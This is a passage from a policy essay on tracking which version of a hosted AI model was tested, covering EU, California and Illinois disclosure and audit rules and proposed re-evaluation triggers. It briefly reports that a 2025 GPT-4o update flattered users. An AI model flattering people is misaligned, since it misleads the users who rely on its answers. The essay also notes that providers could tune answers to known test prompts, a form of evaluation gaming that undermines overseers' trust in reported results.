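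Each update of the Framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog. Someone checking which model was tested would want the same for every served configuration. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep documentation for every model up to date, mainly for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. They publish only summaries of their model reports, and only when needed to reduce risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to learn which version a result covers when an outside checker can't.

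### California's rule on modified models

California's *SB 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). They must publish the report no later than the model (Mayer Brown, 2025).

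When a developer makes a "substantial modification" to a model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report about the modified model. Ristea and Mavroudis seem to overstate this duty when they describe the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify the modification. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the report's contents, which include the model's types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, but not an account of what changed. A reader could learn that a modified model exists without learning which earlier test results still apply to it.

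### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a very similar rule. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

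A transparency report in Illinois must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The required contents do not include a snapshot identifier or a statement that the developer tested the released version. The Act requires machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a computer can't match a summary to a snapshot without an identifier.

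Under the Act, sending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so an early checkpoint shared with an evaluator does not need its own transparency report.

Large developers decide for themselves when they have modified a model enough to need a new report. From 2028, they must publish a framework explaining how they decide. One company might use a change in benchmark scores as its criterion, and another might count only long training runs. Outsiders will at least be able to criticise these choices. But the duty to report on modified models has no separate start date, so it appears to apply from 2027, a year before developers have to publish their criteria.

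Illinois also requires independent audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the main difference between its law and those of California and New York. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire a third party to check whether it complies with these rules. A company that becomes large later gets 90 days. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

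The auditor should be able to check whether the developer followed its own criterion for a modified model. The Act gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which could include weight hashes and deployment logs. However, it doesn't require them to repeat safety tests or compare the tested weights with the served ones.

Yearly audits are also infrequent compared with model updates. Between late July and mid-October 2026, DeepSeek replaced models behind existing names at a rate of nearly twenty a year. An auditor might discover an unreported replacement long after customers had begun using the new model.

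The Act's ban on false statements may matter more in a dispute about versions. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly presented an early checkpoint's low score as the released model's could break this rule. The violation would be easier to prove if the company had named the version it tested, so a company with something to hide has a reason not to name it.

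### Three triggers for disclosure

Terms such as "material" and "substantially modified" leave developers a lot of discretion. Abraham and Bucknall want to replace them with three triggers, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | Change | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Run a full new evaluation |
| Behaviour | A measurable shift in the answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
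| Component | A new system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, compute budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed time |

The component trigger would have covered several of the changes that confused users. xAI would have had to log its edits to Grok's prompt, and Anthropic would have had to log the lower default effort in Claude Code. The trigger might not have covered the retraining of GPT-4o in April 2025, because the weights are not on the list of components. The behaviour trigger could have caught that change, but only if the prompts included the kind of conversation in which GPT-4o flattered people. Requiring a log entry whenever the weight hash changes would be simpler.

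The capability trigger depends on scores, which can fall even if a model has lost no ability. This may have happened with GPT-4 in 2023, but a full evaluation would probably still have been worthwhile because GPT-4's refusals had also changed a great deal.

Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the thresholds, which would largely determine how well the triggers work. Suppose an update needs a new evaluation if it moves a benchmark score by more than three points. If the provider compares each version only with the previous one, ten updates could move the score by up to 30 points without triggering a new evaluation. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version would prevent this.

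A three-point threshold would also be too strict for a small benchmark. With 1,000 questions, scores near 60% and independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference of more than three points about 17% of the time. A provider that updated its model every week would have to run about nine unnecessary evaluations a year. A five-point threshold would reduce that number to about one, but it would miss more real changes. Using more questions, or the same questions each time, would reduce the noise without this tradeoff.

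Providers could also learn which prompts the tests use and keep the answers to those prompts stable while other answers change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and letting qualified outsiders run secret tests, though they don't expect this to eliminate the problem.

### The case against strict triggers

A strict rule could delay urgent safety fixes. If OpenAI had needed a full evaluation before each step it took to stop GPT-4o flattering users in April 2025, users would have had the flattering model for longer. Regulators could avoid this by letting providers make urgent fixes immediately and report them afterwards. A new safeguard would still need testing because it could cause problems elsewhere, but a return to an earlier version should need much less, since the earlier results may still apply.

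Another objection is that repeating a full evaluation for every small update would take people away from improving safeguards. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7, for example, is more than two hundred pages long. Providers might also combine many changes into one release to reduce the number of evaluations, which would make it harder to find out which change caused a problem. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, medicine and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting and re-evaluating changes. But those products generally change far less often than a hosted model, so the comparison supports a duty to log changes more than a duty to repeat every test. Logging should take little extra work, because a provider's engineers need a record of their changes anyway.

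Providers also have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who knew a classifier's exact rules could look for gaps in them. California and Illinois let developers redact trade secrets and security information if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A useful log entry would rarely need such details. If a provider disclosed only that it had changed its cyber classifier for all API customers on 3 July, a checker would know that refusal tests from June needed repeating. The provider could keep the technical description for an auditor, who could compare the public log with the provider's internal records.
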